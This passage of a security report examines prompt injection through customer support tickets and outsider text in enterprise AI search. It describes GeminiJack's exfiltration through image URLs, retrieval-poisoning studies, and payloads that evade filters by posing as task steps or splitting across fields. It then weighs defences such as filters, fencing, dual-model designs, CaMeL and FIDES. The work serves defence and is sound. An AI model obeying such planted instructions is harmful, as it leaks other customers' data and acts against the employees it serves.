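5. Metadata. The connector stores facts about the record beside the text, such as its title, its dates and the name of the person who reported the problem. Provenance can survive here if the connector copies the right fields.
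6. Access list. The connector stores which employees may see the record, so that Copilot doesn't show it to anyone else. This list doesn't identify the author.

### Which author fields survive

Microsoft publishes a set of standard labels that its products use to interpret metadata fields. The set has labels for an item's creator, its last editor and its "authors", meaning everyone who took part in it, but none for text that came from outside the company. Microsoft requires only a title, a web address and an icon for content to appear in Copilot, so an item may have no author listed at all.

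By default, the Jira connector stores more than this minimum, including the reporter's name and email address and the names of everyone who took part. If a customer filed the freezer ticket directly, the address would show that the sender doesn't work for the manufacturer. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the address is retrievable but not queryable by default. Software can read the address on a ticket it has already found, but can't use it to keep outsiders' tickets out of a search unless an administrator changes the setting.

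It is less clear whether the language model ever receives the reporter's name. Microsoft's guide for developers says that only the title label "can be used in prompts" in Copilot, but Microsoft's overview of the Jira connector lists asking for tasks "reported by John" as an example request. Copilot can apparently search by reporter, but it may not attach the reporter's name to every passage it reads.

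When Copilot cites a ticket, it identifies the source by the connector's display name, which is "Jira Cloud" unless an administrator changes it. Microsoft says this name "also signifies trusted content", but it is the same for a developer's task and a ticket from someone outside the company.

Microsoft's connector for ServiceNow tickets stores who opened and closed each ticket and staff's notes on how they resolved it. Microsoft says it doesn't index comments or attachments, so a payload in a customer's follow-up comment or attached PDF would not enter the index that way. However, itelio's *Ticket status updates more frequently in ServiceNow Tickets Copilot connector*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, reports that the connector would start including inactive tickets by default in a rollout between December 2025 and February 2026. A payload in a ticket that staff closed long ago could therefore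 still reach an employee's assistant.

Glean, which sells workplace search and AI assistants, lets customers add documents to its index with their own code. Glean's documentation lists the author, owner and permissions as optional fields. Glean's search results also include a source field, but the *Indexing API* uses it to record how the content reached the index, such as through an API crawl or someone's browser history. A ticket and an internal memo that arrived by the same crawl would have the same value in that field.

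### How an outsider's text loses its author

Microsoft describes access lists as determining which users in an organisation can access each item. Everyone on the freezer ticket's list is allowed to read it, so the list doesn't protect them from a harmful paragraph inside it. The sender may even be on the list, because Microsoft's ServiceNow connector lets administrators grant access to whoever opened a ticket, was assigned it or closed it. The sender's name could then appear beside those of support staff, and the list wouldn't show which of them wrote the text.

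A field for the creator can also name someone other than the person who wrote the text. When a customer phones and an employee types up the problem, the ticket lists the employee as the person who opened it. A phone call is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but the employee might also paste in text from a customer's email. ServiceNow has a separate field for the caller. The indexed properties that Microsoft names include who opened and closed a ticket but not the caller, though Microsoft says there are others.

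Automatic copying can have the same effect. In the setup that Zenity attacked through Cursor, software copied support emails from Zendesk into Jira. Software like this usually logs in with a service account, and Jira may record that account as the reporter unless somebody configures the software to carry over the customer's address. There appear to be no published figures on how often this happens, but a company can easily check its own records.

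Even when the creator field is right, it covers the whole record, and a ticket rarely has a single author for long. Dana adds a diagnosis, and a colleague quotes the customer's second email in the closing note. The "authors" field would list all three people without showing who wrote which sentence. The last editor's name may also get more attention than the creator's, because Microsoft recommends filling in the last editor to make content easier to find and doesn't include the creator in that recommendation. The last editor of a closed ticket is probably an employee.

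Text can lose all trace of its author when somebody turns it into a new document. Support teams write knowledge articles so that colleagues don't have to solve the same problem twice. Suppose Dana has her assistant draft an article from ten tickets about alarms, and one ticket contains an injected instruction for any assistant that summarises it to keep a particular sentence. If the sentence survives, it enters the index under Dana's name, in a document that no customer edited. False information could get through even more easily, because a wrong phone number for a spare parts supplier looks like the rest of the article.

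An article based on tickets may also enter the index by a different route from the tickets themselves. Microsoft's *Knowledge templates support for ServiceNow Knowledge Connector* (2025) describes a separate connector for ServiceNow's knowledge articles, which accepts those that employees create from templates such as "FAQ" or "How to". A company that excluded every ticket from its index would still include the article. There appears to be no published test of a payload sent by this route, and a person editing the draft would probably delete an odd paragraph. The risk is greater if the assistant writes the articles and nobody reads them before publication.

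### How a ticket can outrank a policy page

When an employee asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the stored passages. The most common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here, *q* is the question's embedding and *d* is a passage's. To find *q* · *d*, the system multiplies the numbers at each matching position and adds the results. The lengths |*q*| and |*d*| are each the square root of the sum of the squares of that embedding's numbers. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The system puts the *k* passages with the highest similarity, known as the top *k*, into the model's input.

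Suppose Joan, who works in accounts at the freezer manufacturer, asks whether a customer can get a refund for a freezer whose alarm won't stop. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning, but in this invented example they have three, which stand roughly for refunds, alarm faults and approval rules. Her question's embedding is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to Joan's question |
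|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket demanding a refund because of an alarm | (4, 4, 1) | 28 / (5 × 5.745) = 0.97 |
| Engineer's note on repairing alarms | (1, 4, 1) | 16 / (5 × 4.243) = 0.75 |
| The company's refund policy | (4, 1, 4) | 19 / (5 × 5.745) = 0.66 |

If *k* is 2, the model receives the ticket and the engineer's note but not the policy, the only one of the three that can answer the question. Raising *k* to 3 would add the policy but keep the ticket. A passage's score does not depend on who wrote it. The ticket scores highest because a customer with a problem uses much the same words as an employee asking about it, while the policy covers every kind of refund in formal language.

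The sender of a ticket also controls most of what the search compares, because the sender usually writes both the title and the main text. Copilot matches questions against both, according to Practical 365, a website for administrators of Microsoft's office software, which calls a substantial main text critical for this.

Search products combine similarity with other signals to rank results. Microsoft says Copilot gives more weight to items with more user activity, if the connector reports that activity. A ticket that a dozen employees have opened and commented on could therefore rank higher, although their work on it doesn't make the customer's text any more reliable.

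### How often systems retrieve planted text

Planted text has an effect only if the system retrieves it and the model then acts on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured both steps for false facts. They used three public collections, two from Wikipedia and one from the web, each with between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each. They planted five short texts per question in a system that retrieved five passages at a time.

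The attacker could not read the collection or query the language model. In the main version of the attack, the attacker also could not query the search system but knew the exact question. The table gives the ranges across the three collections, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model.

| What the planted texts contained | Attacker's share of the retrieved passages | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
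|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 2% to 6% |
| A false statement | 36% to 99% | 57% to 100% |
| An order to give the false answer to that question | 73% to 99% | 62% to 93% |
| The question, followed by a false statement | 89% to 100% | 91% to 99% |

An attacker who also knew the inner workings of the search model did about as well, succeeding 90% to 97% of the time. The simplest method that worked was to write something false on the right subject without trying to influence the ranking, and it succeeded on more than half the questions in every collection.

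These rates come from unusually favourable conditions. With the most successful method, the attacker's texts took nearly all five places, so the model received almost nothing else. On a support portal, an attacker would have to file about five tickets on one subject to crowd out the company's own pages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks, so crowding may not be necessary.

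PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and a newer model might reject a false claim about a well-known fact. That would help Joan less, because no model has learned a freezer manufacturer's refund rules in training, so the model has to rely on the text retrieved from the index.

Zou and colleagues planted information, but most attacks in this field plant instructions. An instruction to send out other customers' details has little to do with Joan's question, so the system is less likely to retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into 11 standard collections and asked ordinary questions. The system never retrieved the unadjusted text. When they added a short opening tuned to a particular question, the system retrieved the text nearly 100% of the time with each of eight embedding models.

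The attacker could plant only one item and could not see the rest of the collection, but knew the question and could send text to the same embedding model and see the numbers it returned. Tuning the text for one question cost as little as $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding models.

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. A user asked a group of cooperating AI agents, running on GPT-4o, to summarise emails on a common topic. A single planted email, among many genuine ones on the same topic, made the agents send out SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in about 80% of trials.

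The two studies disagree about how well the simplest trick works, repeating the expected question in the planted text. Zou and colleagues found that it worked almost every time, while Chang and colleagues found only modest gains. The rest of the planted text probably explains the difference. A false statement about refunds stays on the subject of the question, but an unrelated instruction moves the text's embedding away from the question's.

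A support ticket with a payload falls between these cases. Its description of the fault covers a subject employees ask about, in words they would use, so it may get the ticket retrieved as a tuned opening would, without any tuning. But the sender doesn't know what Joan will ask, and may have no access to the embedding model behind her company's index. The near-100% rate for tuned text is therefore too high for an ordinary ticket, and the zero rate for unadjusted orders is probably too low. A sender can cover more questions by filing more tickets or by writing one long text on many subjects, as Aim did in EchoLeak.

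### GeminiJack

In December 2025, Noma Labs, the security research group behind ForcedLeak, demonstrated an attack on the company-wide index in Gemini Enterprise. Gemini Enterprise is Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, and it can search a company's Gmail, calendars and documents. The attack also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search services. The attacker began by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a shared document, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

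The instructions took effect when an employee ran an ordinary search on a related subject. In Noma's example, quoted by SecurityWeek, the attacker shares a document about budgets and an employee later asks to see the company's budgets. Gemini retrieved the planted text and carried out its instructions along with the employee's request. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the instructions could include a second search, such as one for emails from the sales department. Gemini put the results into the web address of an image, so the employee's browser sent them out, as in ForcedLeak.

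Noma explained that companies choose in advance which data sources the system may search, and that those sources then stay available for all users' questions. A company therefore has to trust each source as a whole. If it connects Gmail, it adds its employees' own correspondence along with every email that strangers have sent them.

Noma also said that "any employee" could set off the attack with a search. Whether that is true depends on who can open the planted text. An email in one person's mailbox should come up only in that person's searches, while a document that the whole company can open could come up in anyone's. Tickets are often closer to the company-wide document. Microsoft's Jira connector has a setting, off by default, that shows indexed tickets to everyone in the company regardless of their Jira permissions.

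Noma reported the flaw in June 2025. Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and fixed the flaw by November. Infosecurity Magazine says Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated the two products, so they no longer share language model workflows or retrieval functions.

Noma's post says that Google's change addresses the confusion between instructions and content, which would be remarkable, since David C and OpenAI both doubt that anyone can fully solve that problem. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a different payload would still work, as with Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak.

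Noma staged the attack itself and showed it working on video. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), a note on one press report, classes the attack as a hazard, not an incident, because that report described no actual harm.

### Leaving outsiders' text out of the index

Indexing only what employees have written, the obvious remedy, would remove most of a support team's reason for having the index. Microsoft's overview of the Jira connector suggests that users ask for the unresolved issues in "the customer support project", which would be impossible without customers' tickets. Priya, the recruiter, likewise needs her assistant to read applications.

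Deciding what to exclude would also be hard. A contract contains the other side's wording, the minutes of a sales meeting quote the client, and an internal bug report may begin with a customer's description of the bug. A company that applied the rule strictly would leave most of its mail and much of its paperwork out of the index. If it applied the rule loosely, the index would still contain outsiders' text, and the company might wrongly assume that it didn't.

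A narrower exclusion is more practical. Administrators can have the Jira connector index only selected projects and filter issues by type or date of last change. The freezer manufacturer could therefore keep its customer support project out of the shared index while Dana's assistant still fetched tickets directly from Jira. Joan's question would then bring up the refund policy. Dana would be as exposed as before, but a payload could no longer reach employees outside support unless someone had copied it into another project or an article.

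This protection would make some information harder for staff to find. A product manager who wanted to know how many customers had complained about alarms would have to ask the support team or get access to Jira. The loss seems small for accounts or legal staff, who rarely need the wording of individual tickets.

Indexing only recently changed issues is less useful as a safeguard. It would eventually remove a payload from the index if nobody touched the ticket, but one new comment would make the ticket count as recently changed and could bring the payload back.

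### Labelling text by its source

A company could instead index everything and label what came from outside. It knows which portals, forms and mailboxes accept text from strangers, so it could label every record that arrives through them, including any notes that employees add later. This is less precise than labeling each sentence, but it avoids having to untangle every ticket that contains a quotation. Some of Dana's own remarks would be labeled too, which is a minor error compared with trusting a stranger's paragraph.

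Existing products have room for such a label:

- The Jira connector can index fields that a company has created itself, so a field marking the origin of a ticket could go into the index with it. For connectors that companies build themselves, Microsoft lets developers add new properties to an existing index, and recommends that they load the old items again afterwards.
- Glean allows customers to attach structured metadata to documents that are already in its index. It can also record a document's type, which separates a support case from a knowledge article.
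- In an example design for Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud has a processing step that generates metadata before documents enter the index. A company could have this step add a label according to where each file came from.

The company can do this without a new kind of AI model or a change by the vendor, but somebody has to list its intake channels and keep the list up to date. The label also has to follow the text when software copies it between systems. If the manufacturer labelled everything in its customer support project but also copied bug reports from Zendesk into a developers' project, the copies would have no label. The program that does the copying is a better place to add the label, because it still has a record that the text arrived as an email.

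Outside text is harder to track once it has been used to write a new document. When an assistant drafts an article, the software around it can record which passages it read and, if any of them were labeled as coming from outside, give the article the same label. The software can't do this when an employee reads the tickets and writes the article herself, although she has at least read the text and put it in her own words. If the label is passed on every time, most of the index eventually carries it, because a summary of tickets feeds a monthly report, which feeds a plan. The company would then need a way to remove the label, for instance after an employee has checked the document, and that takes time the assistant was supposed to save.

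A label is useful even if it has no effect on the model. Joan's assistant could show "written by a customer" beside the ticket it cites, which would be more informative than "Jira Cloud". After an attack, the company could search for everything that came from the same sender and delete it. Companies affected by ForcedLeak couldn't do this if their records didn't keep the origin of each lead, and had to look for suspicious wording instead.

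To stop an attack in progress, however, something has to act on the label. Adding it to the model's input would leave enforcement to the model, and Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to how a text sounds than to the tag around it. Ordinary software could enforce the label more reliably. It could remove outside text from the search results of employees who don't need it, or block an assistant from emailing strangers once it has read such text, an approach known as information flow control (see the section on controls).

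Google has already added a component where such a rule might fit. Before an agent's proposed tool calls run, the component compares them with the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. If that check also took into account that the agent had just read a stranger's ticket, it could block an email that might otherwise look routine. It might not have stopped GeminiJack, where the data left through an image in the answer and the agent didn't need a tool to send it.

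## Controls for text that outsiders submit

A company can clean a submission when it arrives, mark where it begins and ends in the model's input, keep it away from any model that can act, or restrict what the assistant does after reading it. The earlier controls take little effort to add, but a persistent attacker can get past them. Some of the later ones still work after the model has followed the injected instructions, but they make the assistant less useful.

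### Filtering the text

A filter checks a submission before the assistant reads it. Some filters flag or reject the whole text, while DataFilter deletes only the part it classifies as an injected instruction. To build it, Wang, Chen and colleagues inserted unrelated instructions into copies of about 19,000 ordinary task examples, then trained a small language model to return each text without the insertion (*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, 2025).

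DataFilter also receives the employee's request, which helps it distinguish a payload from a legitimate instruction. Support tickets contain many legitimate instructions, such as a request to send a technician on Tuesday. When Wang and colleagues trained a version that did not receive the request, it stopped every attack in one benchmark by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless sentences.

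That benchmark, AgentDojo, has an agent carry out tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace that contain planted text meant to divert it. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the most effective of four standard attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded more than 1.2% of the time with DataFilter. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter, down from 81.4% without it. The filter added about half a second and a twentieth of a cent per task.

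Wang and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which a language model with information about the defence repeatedly rewrote the payload. The attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 100% without a defence. Some successful payloads were worded as a necessary step in the user's own task. In the freezer ticket, for example, an attacker could write that support staff have to compare the fault with other customers' recent tickets before answering.

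Other published filters have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their automated search beat three prompt injection detectors, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and a fourth 71% of the time.

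The search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who files a ticket gets no score and may never learn whether a filter caught the payload, so these rates overstate how often an ordinary sender would succeed. But DataFilter is free to download, and an attacker who guesses which filter a company uses can test attacks on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

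Tickets have another weakness, which these tests did not cover: a sender can split a payload between the subject line, the description and a comment. DataFilter cleans structured data one field at a time, so it would never process the whole payload together. Zenity split its payload over four cases to attack Einstein.

### Five real alerts among 55

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large support desk receives 5,000 tickets a day, of which 0.1%, or five, are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious tickets and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Each day it raises 4.95 true alerts (5 × 0.99) and 49.95 false ones (4,995 × 0.01), so only about five of its 55 alerts are real. In general,

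share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of tickets that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Here the result is 9%. Raising detection to 100% would hardly change it, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. A company choosing a detector should therefore measure false alarms on its own tickets, since a rate from a benchmark may not carry over. DataSentinel, which flagged nearly every résumé in Zhang and colleagues' test, also cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 81.4% to 36.6%, as Wang and colleagues found.

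The 0.1% is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.07% of résumés that contained hidden instructions. If attacks were ten times rarer, only about one alert in 100 would be real.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the desk handles flagged tickets. If it deletes them, about 50 honest customers a day get no answer. If an employee handles them without AI, at two extra minutes each, this adds less than two hours of work a day. *ResumeShield* likewise recommends sending flagged résumés to a person rather than rejecting them automatically.

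At 99% detection, a malicious ticket would get past the filter about once every 20 days. But if attackers adapted and the filter caught only 17% of their tickets, four would get through every day.

### Fencing off the outsider's text

Software can also put the outsider's text between markers and tell the model that everything inside them is data. *ResumeShield*, by the independent researcher Jay Barach, does this for résumés. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't end the marked section early and continue with text that appears to come from the employer. It also has three filters. One removes text that a browser would not display, another deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and the third strikes out phrases that resemble instructions.

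Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained attack payloads. All 72 attacks worked without a defence, and 16.7% worked when only the filters were on. None worked when the fence was on, even with the filters off.

The success rate was zero because Barach simulated the screener with a program written to obey instructions outside the fence and never those inside it. The test therefore confirms that the software puts the résumé inside the fence, but can't show whether a language model would ignore instructions there. Barach acknowledges this and expects the real success rate to be above zero.

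Tests on real models give mixed results. Separating the candidate's text helped with some of the models that Roy and colleagues tested, but one kept complying with instructions in it. The Spotlighting defence puts delimiters around tool results. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered a standard attack's success rate only from 42.5% to 30.9% with GPT-4o in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search attack succeeded against Spotlighting more than 95% of the time, and people in their red-teaming contest found another 265 successful attacks.

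A fence adds only about 55 tokens to each request, so a company loses almost nothing by using one. Supabase's warning around query results is a similar measure. But having a fence might lead a company to give its assistant more access, which would be dangerous.

Barach also argues that applicants who cheat with résumé injections face a dilemma. His detector caught every hidden payload by detecting the concealment, and the four payloads it missed were all in plain view, where a recruiter might read them. This is less of a problem for someone attacking an unattended ticket agent, because the sender doesn't need to hide anything if no employee opens the ticket.

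### How a low success rate adds up

If the payload gets through the filter and the fence, the company depends on the model's resistance. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text helps, but a good score against known attacks can overstate its resistance. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with a search tailored to the model.

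The success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in Dziemian and colleagues' contest were for models from 2025, and newer models seem to do better. But even the 6,000 failed attempts that Willison described don't rule out a small risk. If those attempts were independent and each had a 0.05% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all of them would fail.

An attacker needs only one ticket to succeed. The earlier calculation for 200 tickets sent to an unattended agent works for any number of tickets. If each ticket independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* tickets succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

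| Success rate per ticket | Chance of a success in 100 tickets | In 500 tickets | Tickets for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% | 139 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% | 1,386 |

The five malicious tickets a day in the filtering example add up to 500 in only 100 days.

Real tickets aren't independent, because a payload that fails once will often fail again. Sending 500 copies therefore achieves less than the table suggests. An attacker who varies the wording and learns from any replies could do better. A limit on tickets per account slows this down, but the attacker can use more addresses if the portal accepts any email address.

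Adding a filter should lower the chance that an injection succeeds. If the filter missed one malicious ticket in 100 and the model followed 0.5% of those it missed, 500 malicious tickets would have only a 2.5% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but they may well fail on the same payloads. Payloads that posed as a necessary step in the user's task got past DataFilter and also worked against a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text.

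### Keeping the reader and the actor apart

A company can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a payload, and design the system to limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security with current models. They describe six patterns for building narrower agents, based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

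| Pattern | How it works | What a payload in a ticket could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Cause it to pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the wording of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result for another step to combine | Falsify the result for its own document |
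| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and a model with tools never does | Falsify what the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model first writes a program, which then calls tools and reader models | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the request from the input before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

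The paper's customer-service example is a furniture shop's public chatbot, where the customer types to the model directly. The paper suggests accepting only requests similar to those on an approved list, which would block reasonable requests that nobody had anticipated. It also suggests using software to prevent the chatbot from opening other customers' data during the session, which would work just as well for an AI agent that handles support tickets.

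The résumé example is closer to an intake channel. A separate model reads each résumé and fills in fixed headings, such as years of experience and highest degree, and another step ranks the candidates from those entries. Erik's résumé could still cause the model to overstate his own experience, but it could not lower another candidate's score or start a search of Priya's mailbox. If Priya wanted the ranking explained in prose, a model that had read no résumés could write a sentence with blanks for the names and numbers, and a program could fill them in.

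For tickets, a reader model could return one of eight fault types, one of four urgency levels and a yes or no for whether the customer wants a refund. That allows 64 combinations (8 × 4 × 2). An attacker could use a payload to choose among them and move the ticket up the queue, but no combination can express an order to look up other customers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in rules that can give an agent more freedom to act on a yes or no from untrusted text than on a sentence from it.

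A submitted message can still cause an assistant to give a false answer when its output is restricted. If a "yes" in the refund field automatically paid the customer, the sender would only have to get the assistant to enter "yes", so any action that costs money requires a check against the order records.

### What a free-text summary lets through

Fixed fields lose detail, so a support team will be tempted to add one for a short summary. If the reader model follows the payload in the freezer ticket, it might write in that field that the alarm won't stop and that the assistant must check other customers' recent tickets and include their contact details in the reply. The model with the tools then reads this as part of a summary from a trusted component. Separating the models has achieved nothing, because the reader model has reworded the payload and passed it on. Limiting the summary to a few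 hundred characters wouldn't help much, since the whole ForcedLeak payload was about that long.

A safer version passes the summary by reference. The reader's text goes into a variable, and the acting model can place that variable in a note or reply without ever receiving its contents. Ordinary software inserts the text at the end. A payload in the summary then can't instruct the acting model, but it can still do harm elsewhere:

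- The summary can be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty one.
- It can carry a new payload to a colleague's assistant, or into a shared index, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn in their example of an email assistant.
- It can leak any private data that the reader received along with the ticket, perhaps in characters that don't show on the screen.

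A summary is therefore reasonably safe to show on Dana's screen if it is labeled as coming from a customer's text and appears beside the original. It should not go to a model with tools, and the reader should receive only information that the sender is allowed to see.

### Tracking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines a separate reader with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs information from outside text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules and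 allows or refuses the call.

If Dana asks for an answer to the freezer ticket, the program might fetch the ticket, extract the fault, look it up in the manual and send a reply. The payload can't add a search of other customers' tickets, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. The payload could still corrupt a value, for instance by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address as the customer's. The separation would not stop this, but a rule that recipient addresses must come from a trusted source would.

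Because CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs, a long task can fail at the last step after using many model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs, for example to confirm that an approval comes before a sensitive action. It then has the model repair any program that fails this check. The check has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

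Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Wang and colleagues, who promote a rival approach, say such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents considerably less useful.

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, comes with detailed figures. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

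readers(*A* and *B*) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

Only the sender and the support team are allowed to read the freezer ticket, and only the support team and the customer who sent it are allowed to read another customer's ticket. A reply that draws on both tickets is therefore restricted to the support team, and FIDES would block it from going to the sender of the freezer ticket even if the model had fully followed the injected instructions. A separate rule blocks consequential actions if untrusted text influenced the decision to take them.

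Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
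| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent that most companies would be replacing. Costa and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules.

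The loss may be smaller with current models, since the two models tested, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks failed for requiring the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the rules forbid. Handling a support ticket is often the same kind of task, since the customer's text determines what needs doing.

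The zero also holds only if the labels are right, and a company can't supply them if its index no longer records which text came from outsiders. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, so their results would not include a false summary. They also guarantee only that secret data won't flow directly into a message. Someone who can observe the agent's actions may still learn something, which is how ZombieAgent spelled out names by opening one address per letter.

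### Limiting what the assistant can do

A company can restrict an assistant's access without tracking every value. For tickets, the most effective limit is to let the assistant open only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket it is handling. The surrounding software should take the customer's number from the ticket record, not from the model, because injected text could make the model supply another customer's number.

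Read-only access prevents the assistant from posting a reply or overwriting contact details, but companies also have to block outgoing images and web requests, for example with Salesforce's Trusted URLs.

Limiting an agent to approved recipients works better against attacks through web forms than through support tickets. This limit would have kept the agent in PipeLeak from emailing leads to a stranger. But a support desk is supposed to reply to whoever filed the ticket, so the attacker is already an approved recipient, and the desk has to control what goes into the reply.

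An agent can also choose its tools before it reads any outside text, and software then disables the rest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rate of the most successful standard attack from 42.5% to below 7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 81.4% to 68.0%. This control would help less with tickets if the agent normally needs to search past tickets and post replies, because the freezer payload uses the same two tools.

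Human reviewers can stop attacks that get past the other controls, if they have time to check each reply. At 20 seconds each, checking 5,000 replies a day would take almost 28 hours, the work of three or four employees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues also mention confirmation fatigue, but neither group measured it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also note that an attentive reviewer could still miss data hidden in invisible characters, though software can delete those before the reply is sent.

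A desk could ask for confirmation less often, but it has to choose the exceptions carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that requiring confirmation only for emails to outsiders would prevent data theft but not an email asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. Labels allow a more precise choice. If 2% of replies drew on another customer's records and the desk checked only those, the 100 checks would take about half an hour a day, and the reviewer would know what to look for.

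### Dana's ticket workflow, redesigned

The freezer manufacturer could combine these controls so that Dana still gets a draft reply and a payload has little to work with:

1. The portal requires customers to log in. It records who sent each ticket, labels the text as coming from outside and deletes invisible characters.
2. A filter checks the ticket. If it raises an alert, Dana handles the ticket without AI.
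3. A reader model without tools picks the product and fault type from fixed lists.
4. Ordinary software uses those choices to fetch the relevant manual pages, along with the orders and earlier tickets of the customer who logged in. Internal notes stay out.
5. A drafting model, also without tools, receives the ticket and this material and writes a reply. It has no way to request anything else.
6. Dana reads the draft beside the original ticket and sends it herself. The software removes images and any links that don't lead to the company's own site.

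If the freezer payload gets past the filter and the drafting model follows it, the model still can't reveal other customers' details, because it has none and can't search for any. It could invent some, or promise the sender a free freezer, and Dana would have to notice. It could also reveal the sender's own order history, but only to the sender. An attacker who had taken over a customer's account might see that customer's orders this way, but could probably open most of them anyway.

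The drafting model reads free text, which would be dangerous if it had tools or access to other people's data. It has neither. Reading the free text lets it write Dana a reply that addresses what the customer wrote, which it could not do from the fixed fields alone.

The support agent can no longer get an answer that draws on everyone's tickets. To find out how a colleague silenced the same alarm last month, she has to search past tickets in a separate window, where the assistant can read but cannot write or load anything from the web. She then puts the answer into the reply in her own words. Instructions injected into an old ticket could still make the assistant mislead her, but they could not make it send anything out.

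The company also gives up unattended replies, so customers who write at night wait until morning. Anyone who can't log in has to phone. Tickets that report three faults at once don't fit the form, and someone has to keep the lists of products and faults up to date. When a new model develops an unlisted fault, the reader will file it under the nearest heading and fetch the wrong pages of the manual until Dana notices that the drafts no longer match the complaints.
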